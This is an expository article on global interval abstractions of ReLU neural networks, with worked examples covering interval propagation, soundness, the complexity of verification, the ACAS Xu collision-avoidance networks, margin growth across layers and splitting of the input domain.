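# Global interval abstractions of neural networks: bounding a network's output for every input

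## Background: ReLU networks, interval arithmetic and soundness

A global interval abstraction of a neural network is a simpler function that takes the same inputs and returns, for each one, a lower and an upper bound on the network's output. The bounds hold for every input, including untested ones. This matters because training fits a network to a finite set of examples and does not guarantee its behaviour on other inputs, yet engineers have begun to use networks as controllers where one wrong output could cause an accident.

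### ReLU networks

A feedforward network passes a vector of numbers through a sequence of layers. Each hidden layer multiplies the incoming vector x by a matrix of weights W, adds a vector of biases b, and replaces every negative entry of the result with zero:

x → max(0, Wx + b)

The function max(0, z) is called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, and each entry of the resulting vector is the value of one neuron. The output layer omits the ReLU and computes only Wx + b, so the network can also return negative numbers. *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz, 2019) uses this definition. Some papers, including *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), put the ReLU on the output layer as well.

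A small example comes from Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, a set of lecture notes. It has two inputs and three hidden neurons:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂), h₃ = max(0, −x₂)

The output is h₁ + h₂ − h₃. Since h₂ − h₃ always equals x₂, the output is x₂ plus the amount, if any, by which x₁ exceeds x₂. This is the larger of the two inputs. For the input (3, 5), the hidden values are 0, 5 and 0, and the output is 5. Bollig also shows a second network of the same shape, with weights such as 0.33 and −1.03. It is much harder to tell what this network computes, and trained networks are like it but have many more neurons.

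The output of a ReLU network is a piecewise linear function of its input. At any given input, each hidden neuron is either active and passes its weighted sum on unchanged, or inactive and outputs zero. If that choice is fixed for every neuron, each layer is an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant), and so is the whole network, because a chain of affine maps is affine. The input space therefore divides into regions with flat boundaries, and the network computes a single affine function on each region. These functions agree where regions meet because the ReLU has no jumps.

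A network with n hidden neurons has 2ⁿ conceivable patterns of active and inactive neurons, though many may never occur. In the maximum network, h₂ and h₃ cannot both be positive, so only four of the eight patterns occur, ignoring the boundaries between regions. The four corresponding regions share two output formulas, x₁ and x₂.

### Interval arithmetic

Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a range. The interval [l, u] stands for all numbers from l to u, and each operation on intervals gives a range that covers every possible outcome. The sum of two intervals runs from the sum of their lower ends to the sum of their upper ends, so [1, 5] + [100, 200] = [101, 205]. Multiplying an interval by a positive number multiplies both ends. Multiplying by a negative number also swaps the ends, since the largest value in the range now gives the smallest product.

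In an example from Albarghouthi's textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), x is in [5, 10] and y is in [20, 30], so 3x + 2y has a lower bound of 3·5 + 2·20 = 55 and an upper bound of 3·10 + 2·30 = 90. For 3x − 2y, the bounds of y swap roles because its coefficient is negative. The lower bound uses the smallest x and the largest y, giving 15 − 60 = −45, and the upper bound uses the largest x and the smallest y, giving 30 − 40 = −10. Without this swap, the "lower" bound would be −25 and the "upper" bound −30.

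For a whole layer the same bookkeeping fits into two lines. Split the weight matrix into its positive part W⁺ = max(W, 0) and its negative part W⁻ = min(W, 0), entry by entry. If lower and upper are the vectors of bounds on the layer's inputs, then the weighted sums have the bounds

new upper = W⁺·upper + W⁻·lower + b

new lower = W⁺·lower + W⁻·upper + b

*Function-Space Certification for Neural Operators* (2026) states the rule in this form. Other papers, such as *BARRIER* (2026), define W⁻ as the absolute value of the negative part and subtract it. Their formulas look different but give the same numbers.

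For a single affine map, these bounds are exact for each neuron, meaning that no narrower interval contains all of its possible outputs. *BARRIER* proves this and credits the result to the interval-analysis literature. A weighted sum increases with each input that has a positive weight and decreases with each input that has a negative one. If the inputs vary independently, the sum therefore reaches its minimum and maximum at corners of the box of allowed inputs, and the signs of the weights determine which corners. The ReLU never decreases, so applying it to both ends of an interval gives the exact range of its output. For example, [−1, 1] becomes [0, 1].

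Even when each step of interval arithmetic is exact, the combined result may not be. Suppose both inputs of the maximum network range over [0, 1]. Then x₁ − x₂ lies in [−1, 1], so h₁ lies in [0, 1]. The neuron h₂ also lies in [0, 1], and h₃ is always zero. Adding these ranges gives an output interval of [0, 2], although the larger of two numbers between 0 and 1 never exceeds 1. An output of 2 would require both h₁ = 1, which needs x₂ = 0, and h₂ = 1, which needs x₂ = 1. Interval arithmetic does not rule this out because it keeps a range for each neuron but not the relationship between neurons. Carrying ranges through a network layer by layer in this way is called interval propagation. It takes little computation, but losing these relationships can make its bounds loose.

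### Soundness

A bounding method is sound if its interval never excludes a value that the network can produce. When both inputs lie between 0 and 1, [0, 2] is a sound interval for the maximum network, but [0, 0.9] is unsound because it excludes outputs between 0.9 and 1. The interval from minus infinity to plus infinity is sound for every network but useless. Bounding methods must therefore be sound first, and sound methods can then be compared by how tight their intervals are.

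A sound interval contains every output the network can produce, and usually other values too. It can still be used to prove that certain outputs never occur. Suppose that any output above 2.5 would be dangerous. Every output of the maximum network on the square lies in [0, 2], so no input in the square leads to a dangerous output. Suppose instead that any output above 1.5 would be dangerous. No input in the square leads to a dangerous output in this case either, but the analysis fails to prove it because the interval includes values such as 1.7, which the network never outputs. We can't tell from the interval alone whether the network can actually produce a dangerous output.

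The same asymmetry appears when a network classifies inputs by scoring each class and choosing the one with the highest score. If the intervals for two scores are [0.1, 0.2] and [0.3, 0.4], the second class wins on every input considered. If they are [0.1, 0.2] and [0.15, 0.4], *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* points out that we can't draw any conclusion, because the intervals overlap.

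Verification tools usually search for a violation, meaning an allowed input whose output is bad. Elboher and colleagues run this search on an abstract network, a smaller network built so that its output is at least as large as the original's for every input. If the abstract output never exceeds a limit c, neither does the original output. If the search finds an input where the abstract output exceeds c, the original network may also exceed c on that input, or the input may be a spurious counterexample, which exists only because the abstraction is loose. Running the original network on that input shows which is the case. This check isn't possible with only an output interval such as [0, 2], because the interval doesn't identify an input to test.

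All of this assumes exact real arithmetic. Computers round, which can make a lower bound too high or an upper bound too low, so a careful implementation rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up. Not every tool does this. Katz and colleagues used ordinary floating-point arithmetic in their verifier because exact fractions were too slow. They measured the accumulated error as they went, but acknowledged that these checks do not guarantee soundness.

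The general theory behind sound approximation is abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977 for analysing computer programs. It runs a program on descriptions of sets of values instead of on single values. A description can be an interval or a polyhedron (a region with flat faces), which is more precise but takes more computation to handle. Each operation F of the program gets an abstract counterpart F♯ that works on descriptions. To be sound, F♯ must return, for every description, a set that contains everything F can produce from the values described (Gu, Singh and Singh, *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters*, 2025). Sound counterparts remain sound when chained, so sound rules for affine maps and the ReLU together yield a sound analysis of a network of any depth. Interval arithmetic is older than abstract interpretation. Ramon Moore's book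 *Interval Analysis* appeared in 1966, and researchers began to apply interval arithmetic to neural-network verification in 2018.

### Why exact answers are expensive

Computing a network's output for one input is fast, but answering a question about infinitely many inputs can take much longer. Katz and colleagues considered about the simplest such question: given linear constraints on the inputs and on the outputs, does any allowed input produce an output that satisfies the output constraints? They argued that this problem is NP-complete, which means that a proposed answer is quick to check, but every known general method for finding one takes exponential time in the worst case.

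The argument translates a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses, each of which needs at least one of three conditions to hold. If true is written as 1 and false as 0, the expression 1 − max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃) equals 1 when at least one of its inputs is 1, and 0 when all three are 0. A network can compute this expression for each of m clauses and add the results, so its output is m exactly when the assignment satisfies every clause. Anyone who could quickly decide whether the output can reach m could therefore quickly solve 3-SAT.

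This proof had a gap. Network inputs are real numbers, so the proof needs a component that forces them to be 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange (2022) showed in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* that the component Katz and colleagues used lets through every value between 0 and 1. They fixed the proof by replacing it with max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½, which is zero only at 0 and at 1. They also supplied a missing step in the other half of the argument, which claims that a proposed answer is quick to check. They showed that whenever a suitable input exists, one exists that is short enough to write down.

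The hardness holds even for small or simple networks. Sälzer and Lange prove it for networks with one hidden layer and one output. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) shows that deciding whether the output is ever zero is NP-complete even for networks with a single input between 0 and 1 and layers only four neurons wide. For the same networks, deciding whether the output stays at or above ½ for all inputs is coNP-complete, the counterpart of NP-completeness for statements about every input. According to *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026), complete verifiers certify properties of this second kind.

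Approximate bounds are also hard to compute. For the same narrow networks, *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* proves that distinguishing a minimum output of 0 from a minimum of at least 0.1 is NP-hard. A fast method that always returned a lower bound less than 0.1 below the true minimum could distinguish the two cases. So unless NP-complete problems have fast solutions, every fast and sound bounding method is loose on some networks.

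The problem is hard because a network can have so many activation patterns. Once we know which neurons are active, only a linear program remains, which standard algorithms solve efficiently. Sälzer and Lange conclude that the problem is solvable in polynomial time if the number of ReLU neurons stays below a fixed limit. Without a limit, trying every pattern for n ReLU neurons means solving up to 2ⁿ linear programs. Tools therefore fall into two groups, described in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026). Complete verifiers split the problem into cases and take exponential time in the worst case, while incomplete verifiers solve an easier, relaxed problem in polynomial time but sometimes return no verdict.

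Testing avoids this difficulty, but it covers only finitely many inputs. It therefore yields a subset of the possible outputs, whereas a sound method yields a superset. Testing can reveal a bad output, but it cannot prove that there are none, however many tests pass.

### The ACAS Xu networks

Much of the work on verifying neural networks uses the same set of example networks, which come from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The original design looked up its advice in a table that took more than 2 gigabytes of memory, which was a concern for certified aircraft hardware. Its developers trained 45 neural networks to replace the table, and these need less than 3 megabytes. Each network has five inputs, six hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons, and five outputs.

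Katz and colleagues describe five inputs to each network: the distance to the other aircraft, the angle to it, its heading relative to one's own, and the speeds of both aircraft. The time until the aircraft lose vertical separation and the previous advice determine which of the 45 networks is used. The network outputs a score for each of five pieces of advice, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score. The options are clear of conflict, or a weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) turn to the left or right.

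Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network can behave differently on the untested inputs between them. Checking every activation pattern of 300 ReLU neurons would take about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases. Reluplex, the verifier that Katz and colleagues built, avoids most of these cases but still needs considerable computation. One property requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a fixed threshold when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. Reluplex proved this property for 41 of the networks in a total of about 110 hours, with about 1.5 million case splits, and ran out of time on the other four.

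That property restricts the inputs to one kind of encounter. Katz and colleagues also tried to prove an unrestricted property, that a small change to any input changes the outputs only slightly. Checking it requires two copies of the network side by side, which doubles the number of ReLU neurons, and the search is no longer confined to a small region. They succeeded only for small networks.

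## What a global interval abstraction is

One can build a global abstraction once and use it for later questions about the network, whereas Katz and colleagues searched the original network again for each question.

Manino, Bessa and Cordeiro (2022), in *Towards Global Neural Network Abstractions with Locally-Exact Reconstruction*, give the formal definition. Let f be the original network, and let g be a function that takes the same inputs and returns one closed interval for each output of f. Then g is an interval abstraction of f on a set of inputs D if

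f(x) ∈ g(x) for every x in D

The set D is the domain of validity, and the abstraction is global if D is the entire input space. If a network's inputs have natural limits, such as pixel brightness between 0 and 1, an abstraction is global for practical purposes if it covers the whole declared domain. The margin at an input is the upper end of the interval minus the lower end, so a margin of zero means that g gives the exact output.

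Earlier papers define similar abstractions. Elboher and colleagues (2019) require only an upper bound at every input. Applying such a method to −f also gives a lower bound, and the two bounds form an interval. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2020), in *Abstract Neural Networks*, require f(x) to lie in a set T(x) for every x, but the set need not be a box. In one of their examples, the set at a given input consists of all triples (2h, a, b) where h is between 0 and 1 and both a and b are between 0 and 2h. The smallest box around this set is [0, 2]³, which includes the point (0, 2, 2). That point is not in the set, because a first output of 0 forces the other two to be 0. An interval abstraction cannot represent such relationships between outputs.

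### A running example

A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is enough to compare the main constructions:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) + 3·ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂), for x₁, x₂ ≥ 0

Its declared domain is the quadrant where neither input is negative, which has no outer limit. Four inputs serve as test points.

| Input | 2x₁ − x₂ | x₁ − 2x₂ | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 5 | 1 | 8 |
| (2, 1) | 3 | 0 | 3 |
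| (1, 1) | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| (1, 2) | 0 | −3 | 0 |

The quadrant splits into three regions. Where x₂ is at most half of x₁, both neurons are active and f = 5x₁ − 7x₂. Where x₂ is between half of x₁ and twice x₁, only the first neuron is active and f = 2x₁ − x₂. Where x₂ is at least twice x₁, the output is zero.

A crude global abstraction of this network needs no ReLUs at all. Since x₂ is never negative, the first neuron lies between 0 and 2x₁ and the second between 0 and x₁. The output therefore lies between 0 and 2x₁ + 3x₁, which gives

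g(x₁, x₂) = [0, 5x₁]

At the four test points the intervals are [0, 15], [0, 10], [0, 5] and [0, 5]. Each contains the true output, and all are wide.

### An interval for each input, a range for a set of inputs

An output range is a single interval that covers a network's outputs for a whole set of inputs. To compute one, Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal (2020), in *Abstraction based Output Range Analysis for Neural Networks*, first build a smaller network with intervals as weights. They prove that, for every input, the original network's output is among the smaller network's possible outputs. The smaller network is therefore more informative than an output range, because it bounds the output for each input separately. They choose a set of inputs only after building it, and then compute the range by solving an optimisation problem on the smaller network.

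An interval abstraction g always gives a range that contains every output of f over the inputs of interest. The range runs from the smallest lower bound that g returns on those inputs to the largest upper bound. On the square where both inputs run from 0 to 3, the abstraction [0, 5x₁] gives the range [0, 15]. This range is exact, since f is 0 at (1, 2) and 15 at (3, 0). An exact range does not show that the intervals are tight, since the same abstraction has a margin of 5 at (1, 2).

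The reverse step is impossible because different functions can have the same range. The function 5x₁ also has the range [0, 15] on that square, yet it equals 5 at (1, 2), where f equals 0. The range alone therefore gives no better bound on the output at (1, 2) than [0, 15]. A function that returns [0, 15] everywhere on the square does satisfy the definition of an interval abstraction there, but its bounds don't depend on the input. On the full quadrant, no finite interval contains all the outputs of f, because they have no upper limit, while [0, 5x₁] is still finite at every input.

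A bound can depend on the input and still hold only locally. For example, both neurons are active for all inputs within 0.3 of (3, 1) in each coordinate, so f equals 5x₁ − 7x₂ there. The zero-width interval at 5x₁ − 7x₂ is a perfect local abstraction and uses no ReLUs. But at (1, 2), which is outside this region, the formula gives −9 while the true output is 0. Linear local bounds for larger networks have the same limitation, so a tool has to recompute them when an input leaves the region.

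Whether an abstraction is global therefore depends on which inputs its bounds cover, not on the form of the bounds. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) uses the same containment condition but requires it only for inputs in a set P, assumed to be a box. Its procedure builds the abstract network from both f and P. The result is global on the declared domain if P is that whole domain. If P is a small box around one image, the result is local, and a question about another image needs a new abstraction.

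### Five kinds of simplified network

People simplify neural networks for many reasons, and most of the simplified versions are not abstractions. Manino and colleagues classify these simplifications by the mathematical relation between the original network f and its simplified version g.

| Kind | Relation | Where it holds | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximation | f(x) ≈ g(x) | No guarantee | Pruning, distillation, quantisation |
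| Equivalent transformation | f(x) = g(x) | Every input | Lossless compression |
| Global functional abstraction | lower(x) ≤ f(x) ≤ upper(x) | Every input | Networks with interval weights |
| Local functional abstraction | lower(x) ≤ f(x) ≤ upper(x) | Inputs in a small region D | Taylor models, linear bounds |
| Set-based abstraction | f(x) ∈ g(D) | Inputs in a small region D, with one set for all of them | Zonotopes, star sets |

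Approximations are the most common in practice because they reduce the computation needed to run a network. Pruning removes weights or neurons that contribute little, distillation trains a smaller network to imitate a larger one, and quantisation does the arithmetic at lower precision. Engineers usually judge the result by how much predictive accuracy it loses on a finite set of inputs, which doesn't guarantee bounds that contain the original network's output for every input.

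The running example shows that such a measurement can be misleading. If we prune the second neuron, the network becomes ReLU(2x₁ − x₂), whose values at the four test points are 5, 3, 1 and 0. Three of the four are correct, but at (3, 1) the pruned network is too low by 3. At (30, 10), which is not a test point, it is too low by 30. We can't tell from the pruned network alone where these errors occur or how large they are.

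Lossless compression has the strongest guarantee. It replaces neurons that are active for every possible input with a linear function, and removes neurons that are inactive for every possible input. If the running example had a third neuron ReLU(−x₁ − x₂), we could delete it, because it is zero on the whole quadrant. But the network's two existing neurons are each active at some inputs and inactive at others, so the method removes neither. Manino and colleagues report that only a minority of neurons in real networks can be replaced or removed this way.

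Unlike functional abstractions, set-based abstractions lose the link between an input and its bounds. For the small square around (3, 1), a set-based method might return [4.4, 11.6], the exact range of f there. The same interval applies to every input in the square, including the centre, where the output is 8. A single interval is often enough for verification, but it is less useful for understanding how the output changes with the input.

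An approximation becomes an abstraction once someone proves a bound on its error. Schwartz, Nagesh and colleagues (2026) do this for networks with smooth activation functions in *Optimized Piecewise Affine Abstractions of Neural Networks with Learnable Activation Functions*. They replace each activation function with connected straight pieces, bound the gap between the two, and derive an error bound δ for the whole network on a fixed box of inputs. If h is the simplified network, then [h(x) − δ, h(x) + δ] is an interval abstraction on that box, with a constant width of 2δ. The guarantee depends on bounding every gap in full. In their experiments, they sampled each activation function at 1,000 points and left out the correction for error between the points, having found it negligible in the cases they checked by hand. The experimental bounds are therefore not strictly sound, although the theory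 is.

### Few nonlinearities against a small margin

Manino and colleagues describe the difficulty as a balance between keeping the abstract function simple and keeping its output intervals small. They measure simplicity by the number of ReLUs, which are the main reason exact analysis takes so much computation. They also require the abstraction to be exact at one chosen input, the centroid.

Each requirement is easy to meet alone. The network itself, with its output written as an interval of zero width, has no margin but is no simpler to analyse. The interval from minus infinity to plus infinity needs no ReLUs but is useless. The definition above excludes it because the ends of a closed interval must be real numbers, but on a bounded domain it allows an interval such as [−10⁶, 10⁶], which is almost as useless.

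Useful abstractions lie between these extremes. In the running example, we can keep one neuron and replace the other with its crude bounds, which are 0 to 2x₁ for the first neuron and 0 to x₁ for the second. Keeping the first neuron gives an interval from ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) to ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) + 3x₁. Keeping the second gives an interval from 3·ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂) to 3·ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂) + 2x₁.

| ReLUs kept | (3, 1) | (2, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 2) | Margin |
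|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | [0, 15] | [0, 10] | [0, 5] | [0, 5] | 5x₁ |
| ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) | [5, 14] | [3, 9] | [1, 4] | [0, 3] | 3x₁ |
| ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂) | [3, 9] | [0, 4] | [0, 2] | [0, 2] | 2x₁ |
| Both | 8 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Keeping more ReLUs reduces the margin here, but the margin also depends on which ones are kept. The two abstractions with one ReLU have margins of 3x₁ and 2x₁. Giving up the second neuron produces the larger margin, even though its value never exceeds the first's, because any uncertainty about it is multiplied by 3 on the way to the output. Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal similarly found that the computed output range for the ACAS Xu networks varied considerably with the choice of which neurons to merge, even when the number of abstract neurons was fixed.

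Schwartz and colleagues treat this choice as an optimisation problem. They fix a total budget of straight pieces for the whole network and weight each activation function by how strongly an error there can affect the output. They then distribute the pieces to minimise the weighted sum of errors. This is a version of the knapsack problem, the problem of choosing the most valuable items that fit within a weight limit. It is NP-hard in general, but because the budgets are small whole numbers, a standard algorithm solves it in time proportional to the product of the number of activation functions, the budget and the number of options for each function. On networks with 20 to 22,000 parameters, the resulting output bounds were consistently narrower than those from dividing the pieces equally among the activation functions.

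There is not always a best abstraction of a given size. At (3, 1), the two abstractions give the intervals [5, 14] and [3, 9]. These overlap, but neither contains the other. Gu and colleagues point out that abstractions in general are often incomparable, so an operation usually has no single best sound rule. Because both intervals are sound, the true output lies in their overlap, which at (3, 1) is [5, 9]. Computing the overlap requires evaluating both abstractions, and therefore both ReLUs.

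Some abstractions can be compared at every input. If g(x) lies inside g′(x) for all x, then g can prove any property that g′ can. Elboher and colleagues (2025) show that the merging method they use produces a chain of such abstractions, because merging neurons in a further layer can only enlarge the output set at each input. Refinement goes back along this chain, undoing merges until the intervals are tight enough.

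### Building the whole from its layers

Finding bounds for a deep network in one step is hard, so most methods simplify one layer at a time and chain the results. Each simplified layer must therefore accept intervals as well as return them. The first simplified layer may turn a single input vector into a box (one interval per neuron), and the next layer must give bounds that hold for every vector in that box.

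To prove that the chain is sound, let the network apply the layers f₁, …, fₘ in turn, and write z₀ = x for the input and zₖ for the true vector after layer k. Let gₖ be a simplified layer that takes a box and returns a box, and suppose it is sound, meaning that fₖ(z) is in gₖ(B) whenever z is in a box B. Let B₀ be the box that contains only x, and let Bₖ = gₖ(Bₖ₋₁).

1. The input z₀ is in B₀, because B₀ contains exactly that vector.
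2. If zₖ₋₁ is in Bₖ₋₁, then zₖ = fₖ(zₖ₋₁) is in gₖ(Bₖ₋₁) = Bₖ, because gₖ is sound.
3. After m steps, f(x) = zₘ is in Bₘ, which is the interval that the whole abstraction returns.

The argument works for any x, so if every simplified layer is sound for all inputs, the whole abstraction is global. The argument still holds if each layer is sound only for the vectors that the previous layer can produce. Manino and colleagues rely on this because their simplified layers are sound only for non-negative inputs. ReLU outputs are always non-negative, but the network's own inputs may not be, so they add a layer that rewrites each input x as ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which doesn't change the network's output. The running example has non-negative inputs, so it doesn't need this layer.

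Soundness survives any number of layers, but tightness may not. Suppose that the intervals entering layer k have widths wₖ₋₁, one per neuron. Multiplying an interval by a weight of −3 makes it three times as wide, and adding intervals adds their widths. The widths of the weighted sums are therefore |Wₖ|·wₖ₋₁, where |Wₖ| is the weight matrix with all minus signs removed. Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues (2024), in *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again*, state this rule for the radius, which is half the width. A ReLU never widens an interval. If simplifying layer k adds at most eₖ to the widths, then

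wₖ ≤ |Wₖ|·wₖ₋₁ + eₖ

At a single input the starting width w₀ is zero, so all of the final margin comes from the simplifications. For three layers the formula expands to

w₃ ≤ |W₃||W₂|e₁ + |W₃|e₂ + e₃

A margin passes through every weight matrix after the layer that introduces it, so earlier margins pass through more of them. Schwartz and colleagues prove an inequality of the same form for the errors of their approximation, with an extra factor for the steepest slope of each activation function. They also point out that the inequality is loose because removing the minus signs from the weights ignores cancellation. Errors in two neurons often cancel when one has a positive weight and the other a negative one.

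Suppose each layer has two neurons, every weight is 1 or −1, and each simplification adds 0.1 to an interval's width. If no ReLU cuts an interval short, the widths after successive layers are 0.1, 0.3, 0.7, 1.5, 3.1 and 6.3, reaching 102.3 after ten layers. With weights of 0.25 and −0.25 instead, each layer halves the incoming width before adding 0.1, so the width never reaches 0.2. The width compounds with depth when the absolute weights into a neuron add up to more than 1, which easily happens in a wide layer.

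Krukowski and colleagues calculated how fast interval widths grow when each layer only rotates or reflects its input at random, with no ReLUs, so the true outputs do not spread out. They started from a cube with sides from −1 to 1. For n neurons per layer, the smallest box around the true outputs extends about √(2n/π) in each direction, whatever the depth. Boxes computed layer by layer grow by that factor at every layer. With six layers of 50 neurons, the size of an ACAS Xu network, the smallest box extends about 5.6 in each direction and the computed box about 32,000. Trained networks are not random rotations, and a global abstraction evaluated at one input starts from a point rather than a cube, but later layers multiply any margin that an early layer introduces in the same way.

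### Margins far from the origin

The running example has no biases, and this gives it a simple scaling law. Doubling both inputs doubles both weighted sums. The ReLU preserves the factor, since max(0, 2z) = 2·max(0, z), so the output doubles as well. In general, every ReLU network without biases satisfies

f(λx) = λf(x) for every λ ≥ 0

Bamberger, Heckel and Krahmer (2023), in *Approximating Positive Homogeneous Functions with Scale Invariant Neural Networks*, study networks of this kind for reconstructing signals from measurements. They value the law because it means that a network that works for all signals up to a certain size also works for larger ones.

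For abstractions the law has a less welcome consequence. Suppose that the lower and upper bounds are themselves ReLU networks without biases. Both scale with the input, and so does the difference between them:

margin(λx) = upper(λx) − lower(λx) = λ·margin(x)

The abstraction [0, 5x₁] has a margin of 5 at (1, 2), 50 at (10, 20) and 5,000 at (1,000, 2,000), although the true output is 0 at all three. If a bias-free abstraction has a nonzero margin at even one input, its margin therefore grows without limit farther from the origin in the same direction. Its worst-case margin on an unbounded domain is either zero or infinite.

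Adding biases to the bounds does not keep the error of a smaller abstraction of the running example bounded. Suppose an upper bound u, made of one ReLU and an affine term, stayed within a fixed distance M of f on the whole quadrant. Then u(λx)/λ would be within M/λ of f(λx)/λ, which equals f(x). As λ grows, both M/λ and the biases in u divided by λ shrink to zero, so in the limit f would equal a single bias-free ReLU plus a linear term. But such a function bends along at most one line, and f bends along two, x₂ = 2x₁ and x₂ = x₁/2. So every upper bound with only one ReLU exceeds f by arbitrarily large amounts somewhere in the quadrant.

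The ratio of the margin to the output stays the same along any line out from the origin, as long as the output isn't zero. At (3, 1) the abstraction [0, 5x₁] has a margin of 15 for an output of 8, and at (300, 100) it has a margin of 1,500 for an output of 800. Bamberger and colleagues likewise divide the reconstruction error by the size of the signal when they prove limits on what a network with one hidden layer can achieve. Whether a relative margin is good enough depends on the property. A threshold on a steering command is an absolute number, and a margin of 1,500 can be much larger than that threshold.

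Most trained networks have biases. In their 2019 framework, Elboher and colleagues assume that all biases are zero and state that this loses no generality. One way to justify this is to treat each bias as a weight on an extra input that always equals 1. The scaling law then applies to the extended input, but scaling also moves the extra input away from 1, so the law no longer describes the real network. However, biases matter less and less as the other inputs grow.

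On a bounded domain, the worst margin of such an abstraction is finite but depends on the domain's bounds. For [0, 5x₁], it is 5 if the inputs go up to 1 and 50 if they go up to 10. A worst-case margin therefore means little without the input domain.

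## Propagating intervals over the whole input domain

The simplest global abstraction of a network with bounded inputs comes from putting the whole input box through interval propagation once. Take the running example on the square where both inputs run from 0 to 4. The weighted sum 2x₁ − x₂ lies in [−4, 8], and x₁ − 2x₂ lies in [−8, 4]. The ReLUs cut these intervals to [0, 8] and [0, 4], so the output lies in

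[0, 8] + 3·[0, 4] = [0, 20]

This output range is exact, because f is 0 at (1, 2) and 20 at (4, 0). But as an interval abstraction, [0, 20] has the same margin everywhere on the square. The crude abstraction [0, 5x₁] is never wider, and its margin at (1, 2) is only 5.

The range [0, 20] is exact because both neurons increase with x₁ and decrease with x₂, so they reach their maxima at the same corner, (4, 0), and both have positive output weights. If the output weight 3 were −3, interval propagation would give [0, 8] − 3·[0, 4] = [−12, 8], but the true range would be [−4, 6].

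### How interval propagation loses precision

*Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) gives a simple example of this loss. The expression x − x is always zero, but for x in [0, 1] interval arithmetic computes [0, 1] − [0, 1] = [−1, 1], because it treats the two occurrences of x as if they could vary independently.

The same thing can happen in a network whenever an input reaches the output along more than one path. The absolute value is a network with two neurons:

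|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

For x in [−1, 1], each neuron's output lies in [0, 1], so interval propagation bounds the network's output by [0, 2]. The true range is [0, 1], because at most one neuron is positive for any given input.

In larger networks, this effect can account for almost all of the interval's width. *Effective inclusion methods for verification of ReLU neural networks* (Szász and Bánhelyi, 2024) compares plain interval propagation with a symbolic method on six published networks, using input intervals 0.02 wide. The symbolic method stores each neuron's value as a formula in the inputs, so it keeps track of shared dependencies. For a network with four layers of 1,024 neurons, the average output width was 1,088.51 with plain intervals and 1.20 with the symbolic method. Since the symbolic bounds also contain every possible output, at least 99.8% of the plain width was overestimation.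 Plain propagation took 0.058 seconds on an ordinary processor, and the symbolic method took 0.092. With input intervals 0.1 wide, which is still far narrower than a whole input domain, the plain width rose to 5,385.

### Splitting the domain

One remedy is to split the domain into smaller boxes and propagate each one separately. If we halve [−1, 1] at zero, ReLU(x) is zero on the left half and ReLU(−x) is zero on the right half, so interval propagation gives the exact range, [0, 1], on each half. The position of the cut matters. Cutting at 0.5 instead leaves the piece [−1, 0.5], where the result is [0, 0.5] + [0, 1] = [0, 1.5].

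The boxes together cover the domain, so splitting gives a global abstraction that looks up the box containing an input and returns the interval stored for it. More boxes make these intervals narrower. If we divide the square in the running example into a k × k grid, each small square has sides of 4/k, so each weighted sum has a width of 3·4/k = 12/k. The output adds one of these widths to three times the other, so the margin is at most 48/k. Guaranteeing a margin of at most 1 this way takes k = 48, or 2,304 squares.

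With d inputs, the same kind of grid has kᵈ boxes. Ten slices per input would give 100,000 boxes for an ACAS Xu network, which has five inputs. For an image of 28 × 28 pixels, halving the range of every pixel once would give 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes, or about 10²³⁶. A fine grid with output bounds for each box would also resemble the lookup table that the ACAS Xu networks were meant to replace.

Verification tools avoid much of this computation by splitting only the boxes whose bounds are too loose to show whether the property holds. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018) introduced ReluVal, which combines this strategy with symbolic bounds and ran 200 times faster on average than the solver-based methods of the time. But according to *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018), which builds on ReluVal, splitting becomes drastically less efficient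 as the number of input dimensions grows.

### Cutting along hyperplanes

A box has sides parallel to the axes, but the boundary where a neuron switches on can run at any angle. Hjort and Rezine (2026), in *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification*, show the resulting problem with another network for the larger of two numbers:

max(x, y) = x + ReLU(y − x), for x and y in [0, 1]

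Interval propagation on the whole square again gives [0, 2]. On a grid of k × k squares, the largest upper bound is 1 + 1/k, so no such grid is fine enough to prove that the output is at most 1. Some squares always straddle the diagonal y = x, where the neuron switches on.

Splitting the input domain once along the diagonal solves the problem. Above the diagonal, the neuron is active and the output is y, and below it, the neuron is inactive and the output is x. Both outputs lie in [0, 1].

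Each half is a triangle, which a box with sides parallel to the axes cannot describe. Hjort and Rezine therefore rotate the coordinates so that one axis points in the direction of y − x. The condition y ≥ x then becomes a lower bound of zero on that coordinate, and a linear-programming solver finds the range of the other. Propagating intervals in the rotated coordinates still gives an upper bound of 3/2 for the output, because the rotated box includes points outside the original square. But it also shows that the neuron is active throughout the triangle. The output therefore simplifies to y, and another pass in the original coordinates gives [0, 1].

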